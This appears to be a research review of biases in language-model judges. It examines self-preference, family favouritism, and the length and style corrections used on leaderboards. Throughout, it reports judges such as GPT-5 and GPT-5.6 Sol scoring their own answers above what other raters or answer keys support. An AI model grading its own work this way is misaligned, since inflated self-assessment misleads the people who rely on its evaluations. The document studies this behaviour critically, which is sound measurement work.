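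| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 29–38% | 9.1 to 12.3 | 3 of 3 |
| CNN/DailyMail and XSum | News summaries | 47–50% | −22.8 to −17.8 | 0 of 4 |

The first four rows have answer keys or software tests. In the other four, language models decided which answer was better, so those results are subject to the difficulties of open-ended grading.

On MATH500, the control removes nearly all of the apparent favouritism for most judges. Seven of the 11 gave their own mistakes no more support than other models' mistakes. But on MMLU, seven judges clearly gave their own mistakes more support. Results also varied within model families. Llama-3.3-70B's excess support for its own mistakes was 23.3 points on MMLU and −3.8 on MATH500. Qwen2.5-72B stands out for having a significant excess on all three of Chen and colleagues' tasks, at 20.0, 19.3 and 10.3 points.

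Some of the non-significant results are only weak evidence against favouritism, because strong judges make few mistakes to test. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B had an excess of 9.4 points, based on 29 wrong answers, that just missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.051). An excess of that size would matter in practice if it were real. The test for Qwen2.5-72B on the same task used only 20 wrong answers.

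### What 89.6%, 51%, 44% and 50% count

The study's best-known finding is that evaluator uncertainty explains 89.6% of measured self-preference. This figure comes from comparing the third and fourth columns above for each judge. On MATH500, for example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 54.1% of the vote, and the excess over substitutes was 20.0 points. The drop from 54.1 to 20.0 counts as a 63% reduction. The unweighted average of these reductions across the 50 results outside the news summaries is within a tenth of a point of 89.6%.

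So the 89.6% is an average reduction, not the share of judges or votes that are free of favouritism. The same result for Qwen2.5-72B could also be described as a large difference, since it gave its own mistakes 54.1% of the vote and other models' mistakes 34.1%. The average also includes reductions of more than 100%, which arise when a judge favours the substitutes over itself. Capping these at 100% would lower the average to about 85%.

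The conference abstract of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* instead describes the results that remain significant as "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which reads almost like the opposite claim. According to a summary for general readers on the same page, 89.6% of reported instances lack the signature of favouritism. The results for individual judges support the average reduction but neither of these other claims.

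The 51% is the share of judge-dataset combinations whose results remain statistically significant. The conference abstract calls these combinations "examples", but each covers from 20 to more than 2,000 wrong or worse answers. By the published p-values, 28 of the 54 combinations remain significant, or 52%.

The paper's introduction also says that 44% of experiments should show no bias or negative bias, and that 50% lose significance. In the published results, 22 of the 50 combinations outside the news summaries (44%) fail the significance test, but only 17 have an excess of zero or below. With the summaries included, 26 of 54 fail the test (48%), close to the stated 50%. The safest reading is that about half of the tested combinations showed a detectable preference for the judge's own mistakes, and the preference was usually much smaller than the raw rates suggest.

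### Does reasoning still help?

Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the test with judges that reasoned before voting, and found that reasoning did not consistently help. On MATH500, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's excess from 9.4 to 18.9 points and Qwen2.5-14B's from −2.8 to 18.4. Qwen2.5-14B's raw rate also rose, from 35.7% to 45.9%, whereas Chen and colleagues had found that it fell from 59.5% to 27.0%.

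The paper describes a similar rise on MMLU. The raw rates did rise for four of the five judges, but the excess over substitutes fell for all five. Across the three tasks, the excess was lower with reasoning in 11 of 15 cases. This comparison is rough because the two sets of results cover very different numbers of wrong answers (111 and 852 for Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU). The evidence leans towards a modest benefit from reasoning on facts and code, with a puzzling exception for some Qwen models in mathematics.

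### What the control can hide

The control works best if the substitute matches the judge's own answer in everything except who wrote it. Real substitutes differ in several other ways, which can push the result in either direction.

Suppose the judge and the substitute's author both gave the wrong answer, 15. The judge may well vote for 15 both times because it still treats 15 as correct. The excess is then zero, although the judge has voted for its own error twice. If the substitute's author answered 18 instead, the judge may reject 18 and support 15 for the same reason. The excess then looks like favouritism, although authorship played no part.

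Roytburg and colleagues checked this by keeping only the substitutes that reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+, three large judges still preferred their own version: Llama-3.3-70B by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5-72B by 7.9. The other eight judges showed no excess preference for their own. For those three, something in the wording or reasoning of their own answers, beyond agreement with the conclusion, must also have influenced their votes.

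The preference that the control removes may still be a matter of style. If a judge favours a certain way of laying out a proof, and other models write proofs in the same way, the substitutes will receive the same bonus and the control will subtract it. This is right for testing whether judges recognise and reward their own work, but wrong for measuring how many undeserved points a judge's stylistic preferences give to its own answers. Leaving out substitutes from the judge's own model family made little difference to the results, but models from different developers can also write alike.

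Substitutes can also be better or worse than the answer they replace. This matters little when an answer is either right or wrong, and more when quality comes in degrees. The news summaries are probably an example. GPT-4 gave its own summaries about 20 points less support than it gave the substitutes, which came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B. Each substitute had also lost to the same rival summary, but possibly by less. The negative excess may therefore reflect the quality of the substitutes more than any modesty in GPT-4. Roytburg and colleagues find that judges and their substitutes have similar win rates overall (a correlation of 0.85), but their individual answers can still differ in quality.

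### Newer judges

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 more recent judges, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3 235B. These models have also been replaced by newer ones, but they are much closer to current judges than Qwen2.5 or Gemma 2 are. Each judge decided whether a single answer met a single requirement. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the requirement was to pass a particular software test. On IFEval, it was an instruction that a program can check, such as avoiding commas.

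Pombal and colleagues measured how often a judge wrongly passed requirements that a model had failed. They divided the rate for the judge's own outputs by the rate for outputs from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 20.2 for GPT-5 (95% interval 16.6 to 24.6), 6.0 for GPT-OSS-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen 3 235B, whose interval included 1. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge in the study, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A ratio of 20 doesn't show how common the errors are, since it could come from error rates of 10% and 0.5% or of 80% and 4%. On IFEval, the ratio for GPT-5 was only 1.5, and the interval (0.5 to 2.5) was too wide to rule out either no bias or a substantial one.

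GPT-5 writes better programs than most of the other models, so its remaining bugs are probably harder to spot. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them, and recalculated the ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio stayed at about 14 in the two hardest groups and 7 in the next. GPT-OSS-120B's ratio fell to 1.1 in the hardest group (interval 0.6 to 1.8), so difficulty may explain much of its overall ratio.

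Grouping by difficulty controls less tightly than swapping answers to the same question, so shared mistakes could still explain the result. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when writing a program, it may misread it again when judging and pass any program with the same bug, including its own. GPT-5 was also about 12 times as likely to pass failing programs from GPT-OSS-120B, which has the same developer, as failing programs from unrelated models. Similar training could have produced similar bugs, or GPT-5 could favour a familiar style of code.

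Pombal and colleagues also asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own answers that they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. Recognition might cause the favourable verdicts, but the easiest answers to recognise may also be the most typical of the model, and so the most likely to contain its usual mistakes.

More reasoning did not lower the ratio on IFEval. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, moving from the default setting to high effort raised accuracy from 84% to 92%, while the ratio went from 0.98 to 1.63. For GPT-5, the ratio was 1.71 at low effort and 1.60 at high. The intervals overlap, so the apparent rise for Claude may be chance. A judge can make fewer errors and still have a higher ratio if reasoning helps it catch other models' failures more than its own.

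### When the cause matters

A judge that passes its own wrong answers more often than those of an equally accurate model gives itself an undeserved lead, as with the fabrications in the half-point example. This misleads leaderboard readers just as much if the judge would have passed the same mistakes from any model. A third model that shares those mistakes would receive the same undeserved points.

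The remedy for self-preference depends on its cause. Rewriting the answers in a neutral style helps only if the judge prefers its own wording. If the judge makes the same mistake when grading as when answering, it needs a reference answer or the results of running the code. Replacing it with an unrelated model helps in that case only if the new judge doesn't make the mistake too.

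## When answers cannot be checked, how can favouritism be measured?

An essay, a summary or a piece of medical advice usually has no answer key, so researchers cannot tell whether a judge's votes for its own answers are deserved. They also cannot use Roytburg and colleagues' control, which requires answers known to be wrong. They have tried four substitutes: ratings by people, verdicts by other models, pairs of answers that other models score as equally good, and tasks in which the graded models write no text. Measured against people or other models, many judges, including recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, favour their own answers. But every design also measures something else, most often the judge's taste or lack of skill.

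### Human ratings as the yardstick

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, asked people how good each answer was and then looked for anything extra that a judge gave to its own work. They fitted this equation to the scores from each judge j:

score = α + δⱼ + βⱼS + γⱼ·own + λ·family + η + ε

- α is a starting level common to all judges, and δⱼ is the severity of judge j.
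- S is the average human rating of the answer, and βⱼ is how closely the judge follows it.
- "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γⱼ is the judge's self-bias.
- "Family" is 1 if a different model from the judge's family wrote the answer, so λ is that family's bias towards its own members.
- η is a shift for the property being scored, such as completeness, and ε is the remaining error.

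Suppose βⱼ is 0.8, γⱼ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If people rate two answers at 0.5, the judge gives another model's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own answer 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. S accounts for any difference that arises because the judge writes better answers than its rivals, and δⱼ accounts for generosity to every model, so the equation counts neither as self-bias.

Nine models from 2023 and 2024, ranging from Claude v2 and Mistral 7B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, answered 596 prompts. Three trained raters scored each of the 5,364 answers on six properties, and the nine models then judged the same answers. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings warranted. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than warranted, mainly on faithfulness to the source. The effects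 were around 0.02 on a scale where most scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, which can still change the ranking of models this close together.

The equation counts as favouritism anything that raises the judge's scores for its own answers but doesn't raise people's scores for them. Suppose a judge adds 0.1 to any answer with bullet points, and people don't care about them. If 80% of its own answers have bullet points and 30% of other models' answers do, the regression gives a self-bias of 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.05, although the judge would give any model the same bonus. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their estimates barely changed when they added a term for length, but differences in tone and layout could still be counted as favouritism.

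Disagreement among the raters causes a less obvious error. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, averaged 0.28. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but the scores were so lopsided that raters would often have agreed by chance. If we read 0.28 as the share of variation in one person's ratings that reflects real differences between answers, a standard formula gives a share of (3 × 0.28) / (1 + 2 × 0.28) = 0.54 for the average of three ratings.

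Noise of this kind flattens the fitted slope, so the quality term in the regression captures only about half of a real difference in quality. If the judge's answers are truly 0.05 better than the others and the true βⱼ is 0.8, the missing part is 0.8 × 0.46 × 0.05 = 0.018, which is added to γⱼ. This error is about as large as the reported effects.

Rater noise would therefore make strong models appear to favour themselves and weak models appear to underrate themselves, which is roughly what the study found. Noise is probably not the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured itself despite being one of the weaker models. The estimates also stayed similar when the researchers replaced the human ratings with ratings from judges in an unrelated model family.

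### Other models as the yardstick

A judge's choices can be compared with those of a panel of other models, which costs far less than human raters. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) took the share of comparisons in which a judge chooses its own answer and subtracted the share in which a panel of three models chooses that answer. They call the result the DBG score, for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge, which is the panel. If the judge picks its own answer 60% of the time and the panel picks it 52% of the time, the score is 8 points. The method assumes that the panel's own biases are small or cancel out.

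The panel was GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The main judges were open models from 2024. In comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B on general instructions, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, had a favouritism score of 41.7 points, and Qwen2.5-14B had a score of 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models favour themselves less.

Much of that difference may reflect judging skill rather than favouritism. A judge that picks at random chooses its own answer half the time, so if the panel gives a tiny model's answers 8% of the wins, guessing alone produces a score of 42. A strong model that guessed would get a negative score and seem to favour other models' answers. The DBG score is the same net figure as the bias calculated with an answer key, but with a panel in place of the key, so it also mixes votes for the judge's worse answers with votes withheld from its better ones.

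The panel agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons between two Llama models. It gave the larger model 66% of the wins, and people gave it 63%. With 100 comparisons, the gap between panel and people could be off by about 10 points in either direction by chance, so this result is reassuring about a score of 42 but not about a score of 2.

Style seems to account for part of the scores. After DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same "attractive" style, the score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 for Llama-3.1-8B (the version without chat training) and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. The rewriting could also have repaired clumsy answers and narrowed the gap in quality, which alone would lower the score of a judge that guesses.

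*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to much newer judges and used rankings instead of choices between two answers. Eight models answered 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model wrote which. The bias is the average rank that the seven other models gave an answer, minus the rank that its author gave it. The first two columns below follow from the published biases and win rates.

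| Judge | Average place from itself | Average place from the others | Bias in places | Own score minus others' scores (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
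| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). Random ranking cannot explain this for the best models. A judge that ranked at random would put its own answers in place 4.5 on average, which for Claude Opus 5 is 2.5 places lower than the other judges put them. Random ranking could explain some of the bias in the two Qwen judges, because the other judges put their answers near the bottom.

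Claude Opus 5 favoured its own answers more strongly than its figure suggests. The other judges already ranked those answers second on average, so it could raise them by only one place, and it raised them by nearly that much. Scores and ranks can also give opposite results, as they did for GPT-5.6 Terra. It scored its own answers lower than the other judges did but ranked them near the top, so it must have been even harsher on the other models' answers.

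The physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol judged its own answers correctly and the other judges did not. A model that wrote and judged medical answers by its own standard would also produce this pattern.

A panel can also hide part of the bias if it includes the judge or related models, as Pombal and colleagues point out. On HealthBench, which grades medical chats against criteria written by people, they used a majority vote of five models as the reference. GPT-5 still overestimated its own performance by about 4 points relative to that panel. One of the five models was GPT-OSS-120B, from the same developer, so the true overestimate may be larger. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals produced more self-preference than criteria about accuracy.

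### Favouring relatives

In the regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, the Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. Ansari and colleagues found an average family bias of 1.27 places, but that figure includes each judge's verdict on its own answer, so it doesn't show whether judges also favour other models from their family.

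In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured family bias with judges that never graded their own answers. They collected 9,312 pairwise verdicts from four 2024 model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. An obvious measure of bias compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available wins and the other families 46.0% on average. The Yi judge gave Yi 49.7% and the others 50.1%. By this measure, Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi looks neutral.

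But Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's were the weakest. Across the families, this measure of bias correlated with ability at 0.95, so it mostly measured ability. Awuni and colleagues instead kept the graded family fixed and changed the judge. Judges from the other three families gave Qwen 54.4% and Yi 42.1%, so each received 7.6 points more from its own judge. The difference was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama.

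The bonus did not shrink when the researchers added human verdicts to the analysis, although two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs they labelled. The measured bonus may be too low because the researchers counted cases as ties if the judges contradicted themselves when the order of the answers was swapped. These were 55.4% of cases, and counting them as ties hides any favouritism in them.

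### Comparing answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, try to separate ability from bias without a gold standard. GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro first score every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers count as equally good if their average scores differ by at most 0.25. A judge then compares its own answers with equally good ones from other models, in both orders, and the researchers record how often it picks its own answer both times.

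To set a baseline for this rate, the researchers also have the judge compare equally good answers by two other models. They name one of these models as the target and record how often the judge picks it both times. Subtracting this baseline from the first rate gives the bias score. A separate test of ability uses 100 pairs in which one answer scores at least 2.5 points higher than the other.

The researchers tested 20 models on 100 prompts. Eight had a significantly positive bias score and nine a significantly negative one. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer both times in 74.1% of comparisons, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a score of 0.307. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3% of comparisons, against a baseline of 42.2%, for a score of −0.229. Both models did well on the ability test, so the researchers conclude that a capable judge may still be biased.

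The baseline, as Yang and colleagues define it, cannot remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers or a certain style, although they say that subtracting it does. It includes every pair twice, once with each answer as the target. Whenever the judge picks the same answer in both orders, that pair contributes one hit and one miss. The baseline is therefore half the rate at which the judge chooses consistently, whatever the reason for the choice. A random sample of the pairs would give the same result on average.

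A hypothetical judge always picks an answer with bullet points over one without, and otherwise picks whichever answer comes first. Half of the other models' answers have bullet points. If all of the judge's own answers have them, it picks its own answer in both orders in 50% of comparisons. Among pairs by other models, half contain exactly one answer with bullet points, so the judge picks the same answer in both orders in 50% of them, and the baseline is half that, 25%. Its bias score is therefore +0.25. If none of its own answers have bullet points, it never picks them in both orders, and its score is −0.25. These scores are close to the extremes in the study, even though the judge's choices don't depend on who wrote the answers.

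The subtraction corrects for judges that choose by the order of the answers. Llama-3.2-3B rarely kept the same choice when the answers were swapped, so both of its rates were 0.7% and its bias score was close to zero. The separate ability test showed that it was guessing.

The matched pairs may not be equally good, either. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average over the same answer, more than twice the 0.25 points allowed within a pair. Some apparent self-preference could therefore be judges correctly choosing the slightly better answer. The matching has some support, since it agreed with the majority view of three experts on 79.8% of deliberately difficult pairs. But the standard of quality still comes from two other models' scores, as the researchers acknowledge.

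Some of the published numbers also conflict. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B has an overall bias score of 0.124, but its scores are 0.336, 0.466 and 0.540 on the three task types that make up 86 of the 100 prompts.

The bias score is best read as measuring how much a judge favours the kind of answer it writes, which can change with the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to judge its own answers harshly here, but in the programming tests by Pombal and colleagues it judged its own failing programs more leniently than those of unrelated models.

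### Taking the writing away

In the story-idea experiment by Chae and colleagues, the judges never saw any model's prose, so a preference for certain writing could not be mistaken for favouritism. The raw gaps between a judge's scores for its own sets and for the others ranged from −0.90 for Qwen3.6-35B to +1.09 for Kimi K2.6.

The adjusted average bonus of 0.003 points excludes two of the ten judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores for every property. Including them raises the average to 0.181 points. A judge that gives almost everything a 6 also gives a 6 to its own weak sets. If other judges mark those sets down, its uniform scoring looks like favouritism, just as guessing does in the DBG score.

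The near-zero result is less certain than it looks because the calculation assumes every judge has the same bonus. When Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges and let the bonus vary between them, the average was again 0.181, but the 95% interval ran from −0.08 to 0.44, which includes both zero and a bonus large enough to matter. The bonuses varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a bias that all judges share than against favouritism by particular judges.

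"Quality" in this experiment means what the judges agree on, since the researchers did not check the scores against human ratings. If most of the judges like the same kind of story, that taste counts as quality. The judges may also have had too little information to recognise their own sets. A simple classifier could name the model behind a set 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, but it had been trained on other sets by the same models.

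### What a label does

Labels had a much clearer effect in the same study. The gap between scores under the "own" and "other model" labels ranged from 0.29 points for coherence to 0.57 for how much the ideas depend on one another. Six of the ten judges scored sets labeled as their own higher than unlabeled sets, and sets labeled as another model's lower. Only the "own" label affected Claude Opus 4.7's scores, which it raised, and only the "other model" label affected GPT-5.5's, which it lowered.

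The sets' true authorship made no difference, but the design almost guaranteed that result. The researchers paired each judge's own sets with other models' sets that it had scored almost equally without labels. Suppose the judge overrates its own work by half a point. It then gives 4.5 to one of its own sets that deserves 4.0, and the researchers pair that set with another model's set that deserves 4.5. When the judge scores both again under the same label, it gives both about 4.5, so the comparison doesn't reveal the favouritism. Chae and colleagues treat the absence of a difference as a check that the matching worked. The matching doesn't hide the label effect, because each set received both labels.

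The researchers repeated the label test on 90 research proposals, after Claude Haiku 4.5 had rewritten them all in a uniform style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

Model names did not have the same effect on the medical rankings. When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges which model had written each answer, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. A name may be a weaker cue than "your own", since a model does not always identify its own name correctly. The judges were biased even without the names, so hiding them is not enough to prevent self-preference.

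### Recognition or familiarity?

The two best-known explanations date from 2024. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed that judges favour their own answers because they recognise them. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), they found that leading models of the time recognised and favoured their own outputs, that stronger recognition went with stronger bias, and that fine-tuning intensified both. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed instead that judges favour text that is familiar to them. According to Ansari and colleagues, Wataoka's team found that judges gave higher ratings than people did to text with low perplexity, meaning text that a model can easily predict.

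Later experiments only partly support the idea that judges favour their own answers because they recognise them. The label tests show that judges respond to being told who wrote an answer, but not that they identify the author from the text. The medical rankings suggest that the bias doesn't depend on knowing the author's name, but this evidence is not decisive, because the name would add no information if a judge had already recognised its own answer.

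The family study offers some support for the familiarity explanation. On average, the judges gave each token (a word or part of a word) in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave tokens in other families' answers. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to a regression that already accounted for quality, length and similarity of style, the family effect shrank by 61% but remained statistically significant.

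That reduction does not prove that familiarity causes the bias, because models with similar training may find one another's phrasing predictable and also share an idea of what makes an answer good. Chae and colleagues argue against familiarity because they found that judges had no consistent preference for their own sets of story ideas, which should have been the most familiar to them. But all the sets came from the same list of ready-made sentences, so the wording was about equally familiar whoever had chosen the sentences. Awuni and colleagues propose testing familiarity more directly by changing how predictable an answer is to the judge while keeping its quality the same.

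## Is a liking for length and polish a bias or a judgement of quality?

A judge that scores long answers higher may be rewarding the facts in them or just the extra words. Statistical corrections for length usually treat the whole preference as bias. These corrections improved agreement with human labels on some test sets and worsened it on others. Experiments that change an answer's style but keep its content give more direct evidence. They suggest that many judges reward presentation even when it adds nothing, although most of the frontier judges tested showed this bias much less than cheap ones.

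### Three reasons why long answers score higher

Suppose a benchmark measures how accurate and complete answers are, and a judge gives long answers higher scores than short ones.

A longer answer may contain more information. A long answer about a drug might list two side effects that a short one leaves out. Cutting the long answer to the length of the short one would remove them and make it worse.

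Longer answers may be better for reasons other than their length. A model that gets more facts right might also restate the question at the start of every answer. Its answers would be longer and better, but deleting the restatements would not make them worse.

Length may also be empty. Two models might give the same facts, while one of them pads its answers with filler.

Suppose that in each case the judge sees the true quality of an answer, then adds 0.5 points if the answer is long. A simple adjustment subtracts the average difference between the scores of long and short answers:

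| | True lead of long answers | Lead in the judge's scores | Lead after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length carries content | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Length accompanies quality | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Length is empty | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The adjusted scores are right only when the extra length adds nothing useful. Otherwise, the adjustment removes a real lead of 1.0, and the unadjusted scores are closer to the truth.

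More generally, if long answers are better by b points on average and the judge adds c points for length, the unadjusted scores overrate long answers by c and the adjusted scores underrate them by b. The adjustment reduces the error only if b is smaller than c, so with an unbiased judge it can only make the scores less accurate.

The same reasoning applies to polish. In a test of accuracy, answers with numbered lists may be more accurate on average if the models that format their answers well also know more, even though the list itself is not part of quality.

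### How two leaderboards adjust for length

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo, as the judge, compares each graded model's answers with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model beats baseline) = σ(model + length + question)

The "model" term is the overall difference between the two models. The "length" term is a coefficient times the difference in length between the two answers, which is compressed so that extreme differences don't dominate. The "question" term allows for questions that are harder for one model than for the other. To get an adjusted win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted chances of winning over all the questions. The result estimates how often the model would win if the two answers were always equally long.

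After the adjustment, the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on the answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. But LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) found that Arena's voters like long answers too. The higher correlation suggests that GPT-4 Turbo's judgements favoured long answers more than the voters' did, but it doesn't show whether the voters preferred long answers for their content.

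LMSYS, the research group that started the leaderboard, introduced "style control" to adjust for voters' taste for length and formatting. It fits a Bradley–Terry model with a strength for each graded model and a coefficient for each of four features: length in tokens, and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values, so answers of 600 and 400 tokens give 200 / 1,000 = 0.2. It then ranks the models by strength alone.

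Length had a much larger effect than the three formatting features. With style control, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose in the ranking, and GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place.

Both regressions give each model one quality term. If a careful model is wordy on every question, that term captures its lead, and the adjustment removes little of it. But like the MT-Bench regression by Katoch and colleagues, they count a preference for longer answers as bias even when those answers are longer because they contain more substance.

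LMSYS presented style control as a way to separate the effects of style and content, which is too strong a claim for a regression on votes. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji count and a five-step sentiment scale, from very negative to very positive, to the method. It concedes that the analysis is observational and that a positive tone may go together with better answers.

According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the ranking code is now public, and a changelog has recorded changes to the method since July 2025. In September 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that combines human preference with a measure of factuality. That measure adds information about content, which adjusting for style cannot provide.

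### Testing the correction against trusted labels

Xu and colleagues tested length corrections on three public datasets. LLMBar has 419 pairs of answers with human labels. In its adversarial subsets, such as Neighbor and Manual, the worse answer is superficially attractive. SummEval has machine-written summaries with human scores. Nectar has seven answers per prompt, ranked by GPT-4.

| Dataset | Measure | Uncorrected | Corrected |
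|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, Neighbor | Agreement with human labels | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| LLMBar, Manual | Agreement with human labels | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LLMBar, Natural (not adversarial) | Agreement with human labels | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| SummEval | Share of the best summaries found | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Nectar | Share of the top two answers found | 0.58 | 0.52 |

On the Neighbor subset, the longer answer was better in only 13% of pairs, but the judge, GPT-4o-mini, chose it in 40%. On the Natural subset, the longer answer was better in 56% of pairs and the judge chose it in 55%, so there was little to correct.

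The rise from 0.58 to 0.86 confirms that length misled the judge on these pairs, but it is little evidence of how well a correction would work on ordinary answers. The researchers fitted the LLMBar correction to human labels, using some pairs to learn how much weight to give length and formatting and others to test the result. On Neighbor, a rule that always picked the shorter answer would agree with people about 87% of the time, and the corrected judge did no better.

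On SummEval and Nectar, the correction was fitted without labels, on the assumption that length and quality are unrelated. In SummEval, people gave longer summaries higher scores, probably because longer summaries cover more of the article, so the correction removed real quality differences from the judge's scores. Nectar is harder to interpret because its reference standard is a ranking by GPT-4, which favours detailed answers. There the correction may have removed real quality differences, or only a preference for detail that the judge and GPT-4 have in common.

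In Xu and colleagues' simulations, the correction started to do harm above a certain correlation between quality and length. This threshold depended mainly on the size of the judge's bias and the number of answers. It rose from 0.22 for a weak bias (c = 0.5) to 0.60 for a strong one (c = 3), as we would expect if the correction replaces an error of size c with one of size b. It also rose from 0.22 with 15 answers to 0.52 with 60. Evaluators therefore cannot apply a threshold from these simulations to a new task.

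Trying to balance length in the test set can also go wrong. RewardBench, a benchmark for judges and reward models, includes pairs in which the better answer had to be no longer than the worse one. Chen and colleagues, in their 2026 study of edits, found that the shorter answer was then correct in 59.7% of pairs, so the control had reversed the link between length and quality instead of removing it. A judge that favours shorter answers would therefore look more accurate than it is.

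### Using a few trusted labels to decide

Xu and colleagues propose an "anchor gate" to decide whether to apply the correction. An evaluator collects trusted verdicts on a few pairs, called anchors, and ranks all the answers with and without the correction. The evaluator keeps the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected one.

The researchers tested the gate on 60 pools of answers with five judges, drawing 100 sets of anchors for each pool. With five anchors, the gate wrongly switched the correction on in 2 of 6,000 decisions. With ten or more, it never did, although 60 pools are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to 6%.

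The gate is much less reliable at switching the correction on when it would help. In pools where length carried no information about quality, it switched the correction on 22% of the time with five anchors and 59% with 40. With 40 anchors, the gate raised the share of the best answers found from 0.61 to 0.76, while a correction that was always on raised it to 0.85.

The stated rule doesn't quite fit these results. With five anchors, the corrected and uncorrected rankings should often agree with the anchors equally well, and in those cases the rule would leave the correction on. The low rates suggest that the experiment used a stricter rule.

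The anchors must also be free of the preference they are meant to detect. If the strong judge also favors elaborate answers, the gate will tend to count that preference as quality. Human labels avoid this problem only if the people were judging content. Forty labels from a strong judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the cheap judge's whole evaluation of one pool, though evaluators can reuse the decision for similar pools.

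### Cheap judges and frontier judges

Xu and colleagues had 15 models judge overviews of the Moon, half of them terse and half padded with authoritative-sounding clauses. Each pool had 30 overviews, exactly five of which contained no false statement. The padding was designed to add length without content, so correcting for length was justified.

| Judge | Pools | Estimated bonus for elaboration | Best five found, uncorrected | Best five found, corrected |
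|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 1.78 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | 1.45 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | 1.32 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5 | −0.98 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
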